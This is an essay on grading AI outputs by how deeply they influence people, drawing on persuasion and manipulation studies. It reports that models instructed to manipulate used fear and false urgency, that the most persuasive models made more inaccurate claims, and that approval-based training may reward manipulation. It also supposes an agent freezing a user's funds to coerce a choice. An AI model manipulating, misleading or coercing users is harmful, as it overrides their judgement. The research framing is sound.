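# Grading the risk of AI outputs by how deeply they act on the recipient's mind

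## Kinds of influence and how they are measured

An AI system influences a person when its output changes what they believe, prefer or do. A chatbot can do this by answering a question, and a recommender system (software that selects and orders the items a user sees) can do it by putting one video ahead of another. Much of this influence is harmless, and people often want it. They ask for advice because they expect it to affect their decisions. The concern is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, often without the person noticing.

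AI outputs can be graded by depth, meaning how far they act on the mind beneath deliberate reasoning. A five-grade scale runs from factual report or argument, through framing, emotional appeal and personalised influence, to immersive influence, which alters what the person sees and remembers.

### The same advice at five grades

Suppose a person asks an AI how to split $1,000 of savings between a steady fund and a risky one. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave about 3,300 people a very similar task in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, and this example uses their funds. The steady fund tracks 500 of the world's largest companies. It gains around 8% in a good year and loses around 2% in a bad one. The risky fund buys newer companies in robotics, AI and space exploration, and can gain or lose 25% or more.

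Suppose also that the AI always recommends the same split, 80% steady and 20% risky.

| Grade | What the person receives |
|---|---|
| 1. Factual report or argument | "If both funds have a bad year, an 80/20 split loses about $66 and the risky fund alone loses $250. In a good year the split gains about $114 and the risky fund $250. You need the money soon, so I would take the split." |
| 2. Framing | "The risky fund can lose $250 in a year. With the steady fund you keep about $980 even in a bad one. Go 80/20." (The possible gains go unmentioned.) |
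| 3. Emotional appeal | "Imagine telling your family that a quarter of the savings has gone. Go 80/20 and spare them that." |
| 4. Personalised influence | "You told me in March that your father never got over his losses in 2008. For you, 80/20 is the right split." |
| 5. Immersive influence | In a headset, the person stands in a copy of their own kitchen ten years from now and opens a statement that shows the savings gone. A voice then recommends the 80/20 split. |

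The recommendation stays fixed from row to row. Only the channel changes, meaning the route by which the output affects the person.

This scale is a working hypothesis, and no regulator or laboratory has adopted it as a standard. The evidence may show that its order is wrong, or that no single order exists. Depth has several rival definitions, which may not rank the rows the same way. Personalisation's place at grade 4 is already somewhat doubtful. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, see little inherent harm in personalisation, since a good adviser fits sound reasons to the person being advised. An AI that remembers when its user needs the money back is tailoring its advice, but that advice may still consist only of argument.

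The practical question is whether outputs graded as acting more deeply on the mind should face stricter tests before release. If so, a developer would have to examine a companion app or a headset scene more closely than a plain written answer, even when all three give the same advice.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chairs a review of AI risks that draws on more than 100 experts. Its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), concludes that AI systems in experiments are often at least as good as non-expert humans at changing people's views. It also notes that companies have begun to place sponsored content in AI conversations, and that training a model on users' approval may reward it for manipulating them.

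Evidence from outside the laboratory is much thinner. Bengio and colleagues found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or that it works better than human manipulation. AI-generated material accounts for only around 1% of flagged misleading content on social media. They suggest that laboratory results might not carry over because distributing a message often costs more than writing it, people can lose real money by changing their minds, and they may hear competing views.

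Bengio and colleagues expect measures against manipulation to also curtail useful educational, emotional and commercial applications. In the savings case, a costly test for every AI that remembers its users would burden both the adviser that recalls an upcoming house purchase and the one that plays on a father's losses.

### Persuasion and its neighbours

A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that a risky fund can lose a quarter of its value in a year. An attitude is a leaning for or against something, such as liking the fund. Behaviour is what the person does, such as moving savings into the fund. One can easily change without the others. Someone can learn that the fund is dangerous, still like it, and leave their savings in a current account.

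Influence is the broadest term for anything that changes any of these, and it is not wrong in itself. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (Cardiff University, 2024) includes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's example of a passenger who influences a driver by warning of an obstacle and does nothing wrong.

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change a person's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour by communication. According to Cardiff University's *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* (2024), psychologists treat the word as a synonym for influence, while philosophers stress reasons and argument. The broad sense is more convenient for testing a scale because it leaves open whether an attempt is good or bad.

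Rational persuasion uses reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject. In the first row of the table, for example, the person can check the arithmetic or reply that they do not need the money soon after all.

Manipulation works by bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. El-Sayed and colleagues adopt the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between influence that bypasses reason and influence that counters it. An AI would bypass the saver's reasoning if it mentioned the risky fund only alongside unpleasant words, so that the saver came to dislike the fund without noticing. If it frightened the saver into overriding a plan they still thought sensible, it would counter their reasoning, and they might be well aware of the fear.

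Deception is the special case in which the manipulator deliberately causes a false belief, for example by claiming that the steady fund has never had a losing year. Manipulation does not require a falsehood. The appeal to family shame in the third row contains no false statement, and whether it manipulates depends on how much it keeps the saver from weighing the risk for themselves.

Coercion forces a choice by closing off the alternatives. An AI agent that controlled the account would coerce its user if it froze the money until the user agreed to the split. Nudging leaves every option open but changes how the options are presented, as when the app shows a movable slider preset to 80% steady. Akbulut and colleagues treat nudging as distinct from manipulation. An earlier paper by El-Sayed and colleagues, which shares two authors with theirs, includes default settings among the mechanisms that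 contribute to harmful persuasion. How to classify a preset slider is therefore unsettled, even among researchers who work together.

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client's body. A financial adviser can similarly cite figures and appeal to fear in the same sentence.

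An older approach placed kinds of influence on a line, with persuasion at one end, coercion at the other and manipulation between them. Cardiff University cites a counterexample from the philosopher Robert Noggle. Dressing up for a job interview is neither persuasion by reasons nor coercion, so it should fall in the middle, yet hardly anyone would call it manipulation. The two ends of the line are also disputed, which makes the middle even harder to define. The five-grade scale is also a line, and it could fail in the same way by giving harmless and harmful influence the same grade because both are some distance from plain argument.

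Many definitions of manipulation also require intent, and it is unclear what an AI system intends, if anything. Cardiff University recommends asking instead whether the influence is accidental. For example, a video site's recommender system keeps people watching because its designers optimised it for engagement. That influence is not accidental, even if nobody intended to affect any particular viewer in a particular way. El-Sayed and colleagues take a similar approach, defining manipulative outputs by their likely effect on a person's decision-making.

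Process harm is the wrong done by the way a person is influenced, and outcome harm is the damage that follows. They need separating because either can occur without the other. If an AI frightens a saver into choosing a steady fund just before a risky one collapses, the saver has suffered process harm but no outcome harm. If the AI makes an honest case for the risky fund and the saver accepts it and loses $250, the saver has suffered only outcome harm.

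### Measuring a change of mind

In most persuasion experiments, researchers first ask people how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person to a treatment group, which receives a persuasive message, or a control group, which does not. Afterwards they ask everyone the same question again. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the message, including things nobody recorded.

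In an invented example, two hundred savers rate the statement "I should keep most of my savings in the steady fund". Half of them then discuss it with an AI that favours the steady fund, and the other half discuss something unrelated. The average scores are as follows.

| Group | Before | Straight after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked with the AI about the funds | 40 | 53 | 46 |
| Control | 40 | 43 | 42 |

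The treated savers rose by 13 points, but the control group rose by 3 points without the AI, perhaps because the first question had made people think. The AI's effect is therefore the gap between the groups after the conversation, 53 − 43 = 10 percentage points (pp). A month later the gap is 46 − 42 = 4 pp, so 40% of the effect has lasted.

These proportions are realistic. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran this kind of experiment with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and 707 political issues. When they followed up with some participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. An experiment without such a follow-up cannot show whether a change lasts.

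Dropouts can bias the comparison. If the people the AI annoys leave early, it will look more persuasive than it was. Between about 2% and 4% of participants left after assignment. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether this mattered by replacing each missing answer with the person's original score, which assumes the conversation had no effect, and their main results held.

Which participants are counted matters more. The average effect was 9.4 percentage points across all participants and 15.2 among those who initially disagreed, since someone who already agrees at 90 can't move much further toward agreement.

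Some studies count people instead of averaging scores, and report an odds ratio. In the savings experiment, Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to divide a hypothetical sum between the two funds. Some then discussed the choice with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had been instructed to push one fund and use manipulative tactics. The control group turned over information cards. Among people who initially preferred the other fund, 327 of 502 switched after talking with the AI, compared with 153 of 435 after reading the cards.

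The odds of switching are the number of people who switched divided by the number who did not. The odds were 327 / 175, or about 1.87, for the AI and 153 / 282, or about 0.54, for the cards. The ratio of the two, called the odds ratio, is 3.44, where 1 would mean no difference. The shares who switched were 65% and 35%, so switching was a little under twice as likely with the AI, not more than three times as likely.

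The cards were one-sided too, so the experiment measured what the AI conversation added to slanted reading material, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' control group had no persuasive conversation at all. A strong control can even make the measured effect negative. In a parallel task on health supplements, the cards carried glowing or critical reviews, supposedly from a focus group. An AI with a goal but no instruction to manipulate did worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had (odds ratio 0.73).

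Behaviour needs to be measured separately from stated preferences. After settling on their split, participants could stake a real bonus, $1 in the United States, on the strategy they had chosen. About 62% of those who had talked with the manipulative AI did so, against 52% of those who had read the cards. Participants could also ask to discuss the plan with a professional adviser, but the odds ratio for this was only 1.20, with a margin of error that included 1. Talking with the AI thus had a large effect on stated preferences, a smaller one on staking money, and no clear effect on seeking advice.

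All this makes headline figures hard to compare. Bengio and colleagues tabulate effects from a range of experiments, including 40 percentage points for an AI that led people into errors on a task, 17 points for one that argued over trivia answers, and a 16.5-point fall in belief in conspiracy theories. The first figure is a rate of mistakes and the last is a change in how strongly people held a belief, so a ranking of channels based on such numbers would partly reflect how each experiment measured its effect.

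Process harm has to be measured differently, because it lies in the method of influence and not in the result. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model check an AI's replies in conversations about public policy for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. The AI used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given the same goal without that instruction. These counts are rough because the judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear cases, but only 57% of the time on a set of hard ones.

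Even so, the two versions differed much more in method than in results. Compared with the cards, the odds ratio for reversing someone's view on a policy was 2.10 for the first version and 1.83 for the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A test based only on wording would therefore put far apart two versions that were about equally effective at changing minds.

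## What "deeper" can mean

Calling one influence deeper than another could mean at least four things: it might be less responsive to reasons, be harder to notice, change a more basic part of the mind, or cause a longer-lasting change. A scale could use any of these definitions, but two influences may rank in opposite orders depending on which one it uses.

### Reason-insensitivity

The Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas argues that people have a right against interference with their minds, similar to the more familiar right against interference with their bodies. In *Protecting Minds* (2026), Douglas holds that this right covers some actions that change a person's mental states through processes "insensitive to the reasons that bear on the alteration". The change must also be significant, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026). If depth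 is defined by this insensitivity to reasons, an influence is deeper when the change it causes depends less on the reasons for and against that change.

An earlier paper, Douglas (2024), *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, compares ways of getting someone to believe that it will soon rain. These include electrically stimulating the brain circuits behind that belief, truthfully reporting that forecasters expect rain, and pointing out the dark clouds. The stimulation could produce the belief even under a clear sky, whereas the clouds produce it because they are evidence of rain. Douglas counts the stimulation as interference and the other methods as mere influence.

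Electrodes and weather reports are intuitively clear cases, but there is a wide grey area between them, in which Douglas includes deception, threats, rhetorical techniques, framing effects and suggestive association. Framing and emotional appeal, the second and third grades of the five-grade scale, fall largely in this area. A developer would mostly need an answer about techniques in the grey area.

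Douglas's main example is Lucien, a gloomy man whose housemate secretly passes a small current through his brain while he sleeps. His mood lifts for a week, but the act still seems wrong. Douglas tries to find out why by changing the case to rule out one explanation at a time. In one version, the gloom was already beyond Lucien's control, so he loses no control. In another, somebody else had caused it with a drug, so he loses no independence. In the last, the gloom occurs only in dreams that he never remembers, so the current does not affect his reasoning either. Douglas thinks the housemate still wrongs Lucien at least mildly, and that a right against mental interference best explains why. The argument will not persuade anyone who sees nothing wrong in the dream case.

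In another version, the housemate uses no electrodes but plays a buzzing sound that Lucien unconsciously associates with good news, and the dream becomes happier. This also looks like interference, but if every influence that bypassed reasoning counted, wearing perfume on a date would count too. In 2024, Douglas left open which influences count. *Protecting Minds* extends the right to some psychological influences, including subliminal images and loot boxes (video game purchases with random contents), but in *New Book*, a post for the Uehiro Oxford Institute, Douglas writes only that these "likely" fall within the right.

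Ratoff (2024), in *The Right to Mental Autonomy*, takes a stricter view, that influencing someone's thinking is fully permissible only if the influence tries to engage their reason. This would rule out any advertisement or nudge that gives no reasons. But Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that a nudged person can still reason well, because many mental shortcuts are good rules and people can drop them when they see a better way. For example, a saver might leave an app's slider at its default of 80% in the steady fund because defaults are usually sensible, then move it when she learns that the app earns a commission on that fund. Her original choice was therefore already partly sensitive to reasons.

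Researchers could measure this by changing the reasons while keeping the method the same. Suppose an AI recommends the steady fund to savers who need their money next year, for whom this is good advice, and to savers who can wait thirty years, for whom it is poor advice. In a hypothetical result, a plain argument persuades 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, while a frightening video persuades 45% and 42%. The gap is 40 percentage points for the argument and 3 for the video, so the video's effect depends much less on the reasons. The video also persuades more than twice the share of savers for whom the advice is poor.

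An older distinction is based instead on how an intervention reaches the brain. Ligthart (2025), in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, quotes the version that the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel proposed in 2014. Indirect interventions arrive through the senses and pass through a person's psychological mechanisms, even if the person never consciously notices them. Direct interventions, such as drugs and brain stimulation, reach the brain by other routes. The usual argument that this difference matters is that people can question what they consciously perceive, but have less control over a subliminal message and little or none over a drug.

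The route alone is not much use for grading AI outputs. Text, feeds and headset scenes all arrive through the eyes and ears, so all five grades are indirect. Bublitz and Merkel also thought that indirect influence could be harmful. *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (Douglas and Forsberg, 2021) lists their examples of mental interference, which include subliminal images in an online store as well as spiked drinks and implanted electrodes.

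Others doubt that the route matters morally at all. Ligthart cites the philosopher Neil Levy, whose "ethical parity principle" treats changes to the brain and to a person's surroundings alike. Levy argues that indirect influences cause far more injustice and harm overall than direct ones. Ligthart also notes that the European Court of Human Rights has found that defamation harmed a person's psychological integrity, and that well-founded fear caused by spoken threats can infringe the right too. Limiting the right to direct interventions would give people less protection than they have now. Ligthart would therefore consider directness only later, when a court decides whether an interference was justified.

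### Lack of awareness

On another definition, an influence is deeper the less the person notices it. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) describes manipulation as hidden influence, "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". In *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (2019), they add that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. A company that learns when a user is lonely and offers a subscription at that moment would fit this description if the user didn't know why the offer appeared.

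People can miss different parts of an influence. Someone shown an image that is masked by another picture after a few hundredths of a second may not know the first image was there. A gamer sees the loot box but may not notice how it strengthens the urge to play. Someone who asks a chatbot for a hotel may read the recommendation without learning that the hotel paid for it. Anyone designing a scale based on awareness would have to decide how much each kind of ignorance counts, and Susser and colleagues' short definition does not settle that.

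Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, objects that manipulation is sometimes overt. A father who guilt-trips his daughter by sighing that he will spend Christmas alone is not hiding much, and she may know exactly what he is doing as she cancels her holiday. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk concludes that manipulators are alike in being careless. He later replaced "carelessness" with "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because the first word suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many are cunning. In his view, a manipulator chooses a method because it works and does not care whether it shows the other person the reasons. His example is people who share fake news to signal which group they belong to.

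Indifference describes the influencer, so it cannot be used to measure how deeply something acts on the recipient. It does help with selection, where a saver may reason well from a list of true facts and the fault may lie entirely in how somebody chose them.

Douglas's housemate case also counts against measuring depth by awareness alone. Suppose Lucien knows about the plan in advance and could stop it by locking his bedroom door, but never gets around to it. Douglas finds the stimulation just as wrong, and it is no more sensitive to reasons than in the original case.

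Hidden influence can also be innocent. A good typeface makes a sound argument easier to follow, though few readers notice it. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue more broadly, in reply to Susser and colleagues, that whether manipulative technology actually makes people lose autonomy is an empirical question that needs testing.

Awareness still matters because people can't consent to an influence they don't know about. Ligthart argues that someone who opens a newspaper or keeps listening to a friend's argument consents, at least implicitly, to its effect on their views. A hidden influence therefore lacks a defence that an open one might have, even when both have the same effect.

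### The mental stage affected

Depth might also depend on which part of the mind an influence changes. In the 1960s the psychologist William McGuire broke persuasion into a series of steps: a person has to attend to a message, understand it, accept it and remember it before acting on it. A similar but simple scale would run from perception through attention and belief to values, and an influence would count as deeper the further along the scale it reached.

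Either values or perception could count as the deep end. Values seem deep because they shape so much of a person's life. But perception comes earlier, and everything later relies on it, so someone who sees a false scene may reason faultlessly and still reach a false conclusion. The five-grade scale, with immersive influence at the top, treats perception and memory as deep. Anyone who puts values at the deep end would have to grade some plain arguments above most headset scenes.

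The chain also has no obvious place for emotions and desires. A phobia can persist in someone who believes they are in no danger, so it doesn't belong under belief.

Thomas Douglas offers a better way to rank mental states, by their importance. In an online note to page 99 of *Protecting Minds* (2026), he suggests that a state can be important because many others depend on it, as with the belief that the scientific method is a reliable guide to the truth. A state can also be important simply because the person identifies with it, even if it now affects little else, as with an attachment to a friend who died long ago. Interference with a more important state may be greater, and possibly more wrong.

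Douglas is unsure whether knock-on effects should count. A drug slipped into someone's coffee might directly lift their mood, and the better mood might then be part of the reason they develop a passion for model trains. The same question arises if a chatbot makes a lonely user slightly more cheerful, and the user then rings an old friend and decides to move cities. If knock-on effects count, the chatbot's influence includes these later changes to the user's life as well as the change in mood.

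Even a clear ranking of changes by importance would measure only their size. Douglas and Forsberg doubt that a persuasive argument infringes mental integrity, however much it changes a person's mind and even if they never agreed to hear it. In *The Mystery of Mental Integrity*, Zohny, Lyreskog, Singh and colleagues (2023) imagine a loved one sincerely telling someone that they are a disappointment. They think the remark could be devastating but don't think that gives anyone a right to be protected from hearing it.

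### Persistence

The last definition, and the easiest to measure, is that an influence is deeper the longer its effect lasts after it stops. This draws on the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman, whose *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958) separates three processes by which people accept influence. In compliance, they go along to gain a reward or avoid a punishment. In identification, they adopt a view because it is tied to a relationship or group that matters to them. In internalisation, they accept a view because it fits what they believe and value.

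Kelman tested the theory in 1954 on students at a Black college, shortly before the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools. The students heard a recorded interview that argued for keeping some Black colleges all-Black whatever the Court decided. Kelman introduced the speaker to some students as a man who controlled funds for their college, to others as an admired student leader, and to others as an expert. Everyone then answered one questionnaire that the speaker would supposedly see, an anonymous one straight afterwards, and another a week or more later in a different setting. Agreement with the man who controlled the money fell once the answers were anonymous. Agreement with the student leader held up on the anonymous questionnaire but faded by the later session, while agreement with the expert largely lasted.

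The experiment shows why measuring only once, right after a message, can mislead. On the first questionnaire, a student who feared for the college's funding could answer much like one who had been convinced.

How long a change lasts is weak evidence of how it came about. An internalised view lasts because it fits the rest of a person's beliefs, which is also what people hope for from a good education. A false belief may last just as long if nobody corrects it. Kelman treated his three processes as qualitatively different rather than as amounts of one thing, and he still described them that way nearly fifty years later in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006).

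### Deep thought and deep intrusion

The American psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model around 1980, partly to explain why some persuasion lasts and some does not. Elaboration means thinking about the content of a message, and its likelihood depends on a person's motivation and ability to think. When both are high, people tend to take the central route, weighing the arguments against what they already know. When either is low, they tend to take the peripheral route, relying on cues such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. The two routes are ends of a range, and most persuasion involves some of each.

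In a well-known experiment published in 1981, Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman presented undergraduates with a proposal to require students to pass a large exam before graduating. Some heard that the requirement might start the next year, and others that it was ten years away. The arguments were either strong or weak, and came from either an expert commission or a high-school class. Students who might have to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while the source mattered more to those who would have graduated by then.

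This experiment also measured reason-sensitivity by varying the strength of the reasons separately from everything else. The students heard the same arguments through the same channel, but how much the quality of those arguments mattered depended on what the students had at stake. This is a problem for any scale that assigns a fixed depth to each channel. A chatbot's plain written answer might influence one user by engaging their reasoning and another, who is tired or indifferent, mainly by sounding expert.

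The model predicts that attitudes formed by careful thought will last longer, stand up better to counterarguments and guide behaviour more reliably. In 1992, Curtis Haugtvedt and Petty tested the first prediction by showing people an advertisement. At first, people who enjoy thinking liked the product about as much as people who don't, but two days later the effect had faded less among those who enjoy thinking.

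"Deep" therefore has two nearly opposite meanings. Deep processing means a person has thought a message through, and deep intrusion means the message influenced them without their reasoning about it. If the elaboration likelihood model is right, deep processing tends to produce the more lasting change, so a scale based on persistence would often rate an honest, well-argued message as deeper than a trick.

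The amount of thought behind an attitude or habit only roughly predicts how long it will last. Repeated rewards can build a habit that lasts for years without much thought about whether it is worthwhile. People may also think hard in a biased way, as Petty and Cacioppo allowed, and someone who studies a one-sided set of facts at length may end up with a mistaken view that is very hard to change.

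### Five cases

Five simple cases bring out the differences between the definitions.

- **A sound argument.** A lawyer asks an AI for the best case against eating meat, spends months trying to refute it, fails, and retrains to work in animal welfare.
- **A masked image.** A video app flashes a drink's logo too briefly for a viewer to see, and the viewer becomes slightly more likely to choose that drink. (The small effect is an assumption, since researchers dispute how well such images work outside the laboratory.)
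- **One-sided facts.** A saver asks about a fund, and the AI lists only true facts about its losses.
- **A loot box.** A gamer pays for boxes with random contents, and the occasional prize makes him want to keep playing.
- **Chosen therapy.** A patient who is afraid of heights asks for virtual-reality therapy, stands on a simulated balcony week after week, and gradually loses the fear.

The table ranks the cases under each definition, where 1 is the deepest and an equals sign marks a tie. The mental stage column uses Douglas's idea of importance, which puts values at the deepest end of the scale.

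| Case | Reason-insensitivity | Lack of awareness | Mental stage | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | 5: finding a flaw would have changed the outcome | 4=: the lawyer asked for the argument and examined it | 1: changes the lawyer's values | 1: lasts for years |
| Masked image | 1=: works whether or not the drink is any good | 1: the viewer never sees it | 5: shifts a passing preference | 5: probably fades within minutes |
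| One-sided facts | 4: the saver's belief follows the listed facts but cannot follow the missing ones | 2: nothing shows that facts are missing | 3=: changes one belief | 4: lasts until the saver hears the other side |
| Loot box | 1=: prizes strengthen the urge whether or not the game is worth the money | 3: the gamer sees the box but may miss its effect | 3=: changes one desire | 3: the habit can outlast the prizes |
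| Chosen therapy | 3: the fear falls although the patient already knew that balconies were safe | 4=: the therapist explained the method | 2: removes a fear that limited many choices | 2: lasts for months or years |

Some of these ranks are debatable. The therapy might work because the patient learns that nothing bad happens on a balcony, which would make it more sensitive to reasons than the table suggests. A loot-box habit might vanish as soon as the gamer gets bored. Small corrections would not remove the main disagreement, though. The masked image ranks at the top for reason-insensitivity and lack of awareness and at the bottom for mental stage and persistence, while the sound argument ranks the opposite way on all four.

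The five cases form ten pairs. Depth can be a single scale only if the definitions agree on which case in each pair is deeper. Lack of awareness and persistence disagree on nine pairs and tie on one. Reason-insensitivity and persistence disagree on seven. Mental stage and persistence agree on nine pairs and tie on one, because both reflect how much of a person's life the influence changes.

Reason-insensitivity and lack of awareness agree on six pairs and disagree on two, both involving the one-sided facts. The missing facts are well hidden, but the saver still reasons from the listed ones. A grader who asked only whether the influence engaged the saver's reasoning would therefore find the AI's answer fairly harmless. The grader would catch the problem by asking, as Klenk does, whether somebody chose the facts to show the saver the reasons.

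The five-grade scale does not clearly match any of the columns. It would put the sound argument at grade 1 and the one-sided facts at grade 2, which is plausible. It would put the therapy at grade 5 because it uses a headset, even though the patient asked for it and understands how it works. The masked image and the loot box have no obvious grade. A loot box is neither an argument nor a frame, and it does not have to be emotional, personalised or immersive. Yet it is one of Douglas's examples of mental interference.

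Reason-insensitivity is the best of the four criteria for deciding which AI outputs need stricter tests, and the closest to the ordinary idea of acting beneath deliberate reasoning. Persistence and mental stage, used on their own, would prioritise stricter tests for a tutor who changes students' values by honest argument and exempt a subliminal advertisement from them. Lack of awareness would identify the advertisement, but it would underrate the risk of the loot box and of the open guilt trips that Klenk has in mind.

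Even so, an influence can score high for reason-insensitivity when little is at stake. The masked image ties for the highest score, but it changes only one choice of drink, which may be too trivial to infringe Douglas's right at all. An evaluator would need a separate score for the size of the change, based on how important the altered mental state is and how long the change lasts. Combining the two scores too early would hide which one was high. On scales from 0 to 10, a trivial influence that ignores reasons completely (10 for reason-insensitivity, 0 for size) would average 5, and so would a life-changing one that follows reasons perfectly (0 and 10).

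Consent would have to be a third entry, since none of the four definitions includes it. Forcing the same headset sessions on the patient would not change how sensitive the process is to reasons, the loss of fear might last just as long, and the patient would still be fully aware of what was happening. All four scores could stay the same, even though the forced sessions would be an assault on the patient's mind rather than a treatment. Loot boxes are harder to judge, because a gamer who agrees to buy a random prize has not clearly agreed to a stronger urge to buy the next one.

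## Factual reports and arguments

Grade 1 covers outputs meant to change a person's mind by stating facts or giving reasons. An AI gives a factual report when it tells a saver that a risky fund can lose 25% in a year. It makes an argument when it adds that the saver needs the money soon and should therefore avoid that fund.

People usually rank factual reports and arguments as the safest grade because the recipient can check the facts and dispute the reasoning. If people test the claims they hear, false claims should fail more often than true ones. That should make it harder for an AI to argue people into a bad choice than a good one, but checking doesn't limit a frightening video in the same way.

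Both reasons depend on people actually checking. A claim can be easy to check and still go unchecked, especially if it comes with twenty others.

### What makes AI arguments persuasive

In the largest test so far, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments on political persuasion in Britain with 19 language models between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

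Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with a model changed participants' opinions more than only reading a 200-word message it had written. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 percentage points, and conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more than the message did. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points, and conversation moved them 3.6 points more.

The researchers also gave the model one of eight instructions at random in each conversation. The basic instruction was just to be as persuasive as possible. Six others were to present facts and evidence, tell stories, point out that similar people agreed, connect the issue to the participant's moral values, ask about the participant's views before arguing, or borrow techniques from debates in the UK Parliament. The eighth described all six strategies and let the model choose.

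Telling the model to present facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be persuasive. The second-best instruction beat the basic one by only 1.4 points, and two others, appealing to moral values and asking about views first, did worse than the basic one.

To find out why, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. "The fund lost 2% last year" would count, but "you will sleep better" would not. Two professional fact-checkers went through 198 of the messages and reached similar totals (a correlation of 0.87). Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

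This does not show that adding a claim to a conversation reliably adds 0.30 points, because the researchers randomised the instructions rather than the claims. An instruction to use evidence may also change how relevant or confident a reply sounds. The correlation between density and persuasion was 0.76, but the uncertainty interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

However, the same pattern appeared in other parts of the experiments. In one, the researchers had a model write at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, and open models whose replies were selected this way also made more claims. Across all conditions, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

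Model size mattered less than might be expected. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model trained with 100 times as much computing power as the leading models of early 2025 would gain about 3.2 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different final training, differed by 3.5 points.

More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. A second AI system with access to web search rated 81% of all claims accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to present facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than its predecessor, and its claims were accurate about 12.5 percentage points less often.

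Hackenburg and colleagues then used machine learning to pick out the 500 conversations predicted to be the most persuasive, given the model, the training and the instruction. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. They contained an average of 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, while the average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

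The advantage of the fact-based instruction may not hold for every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to four models in an experiment with 12,988 people on the US minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. The instruction made no clear difference overall. With GPT-4.1, it raised support for the AI's side by 12.7 points, less than the 17.1 points from a plain instruction to persuade.

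### AI against skilled persuaders

People can argue from facts too, which raises the question of whether an AI does anything a well-informed person could not. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in typed conversations about ten UK policies, without telling participants whether their partner was human. The AI models all had the fact-based instruction.

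The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
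| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They came back making 54% more claims, but their improvement in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. (The last row compares them only with the AI in the same experiment. Measured that way, the AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points.)

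The AI lost its lead when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It then did no better than the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 either way. Without these limits, it answered in under a second with 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, the number of claims per conversation fell from around 37 to 12. Participants also rated the AI's arguments as weaker and said they learned less, and these ratings fell nearly twice as far as those for enjoyment or feeling understood.

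This fits the idea that AI persuades by supplying more information, but the restriction changed several things at once. The slower AI also gave people a minute and a half between messages to think of objections, which might have reduced its effect even if the number of claims had stayed the same.

The effects faded a good deal. In the 2025 experiments, roughly two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Five to ten months after the 2026 contest, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. If depth means persistence, one conversation full of facts is fairly shallow, although the effects of repeated conversations might add up.

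### From opinions to actions

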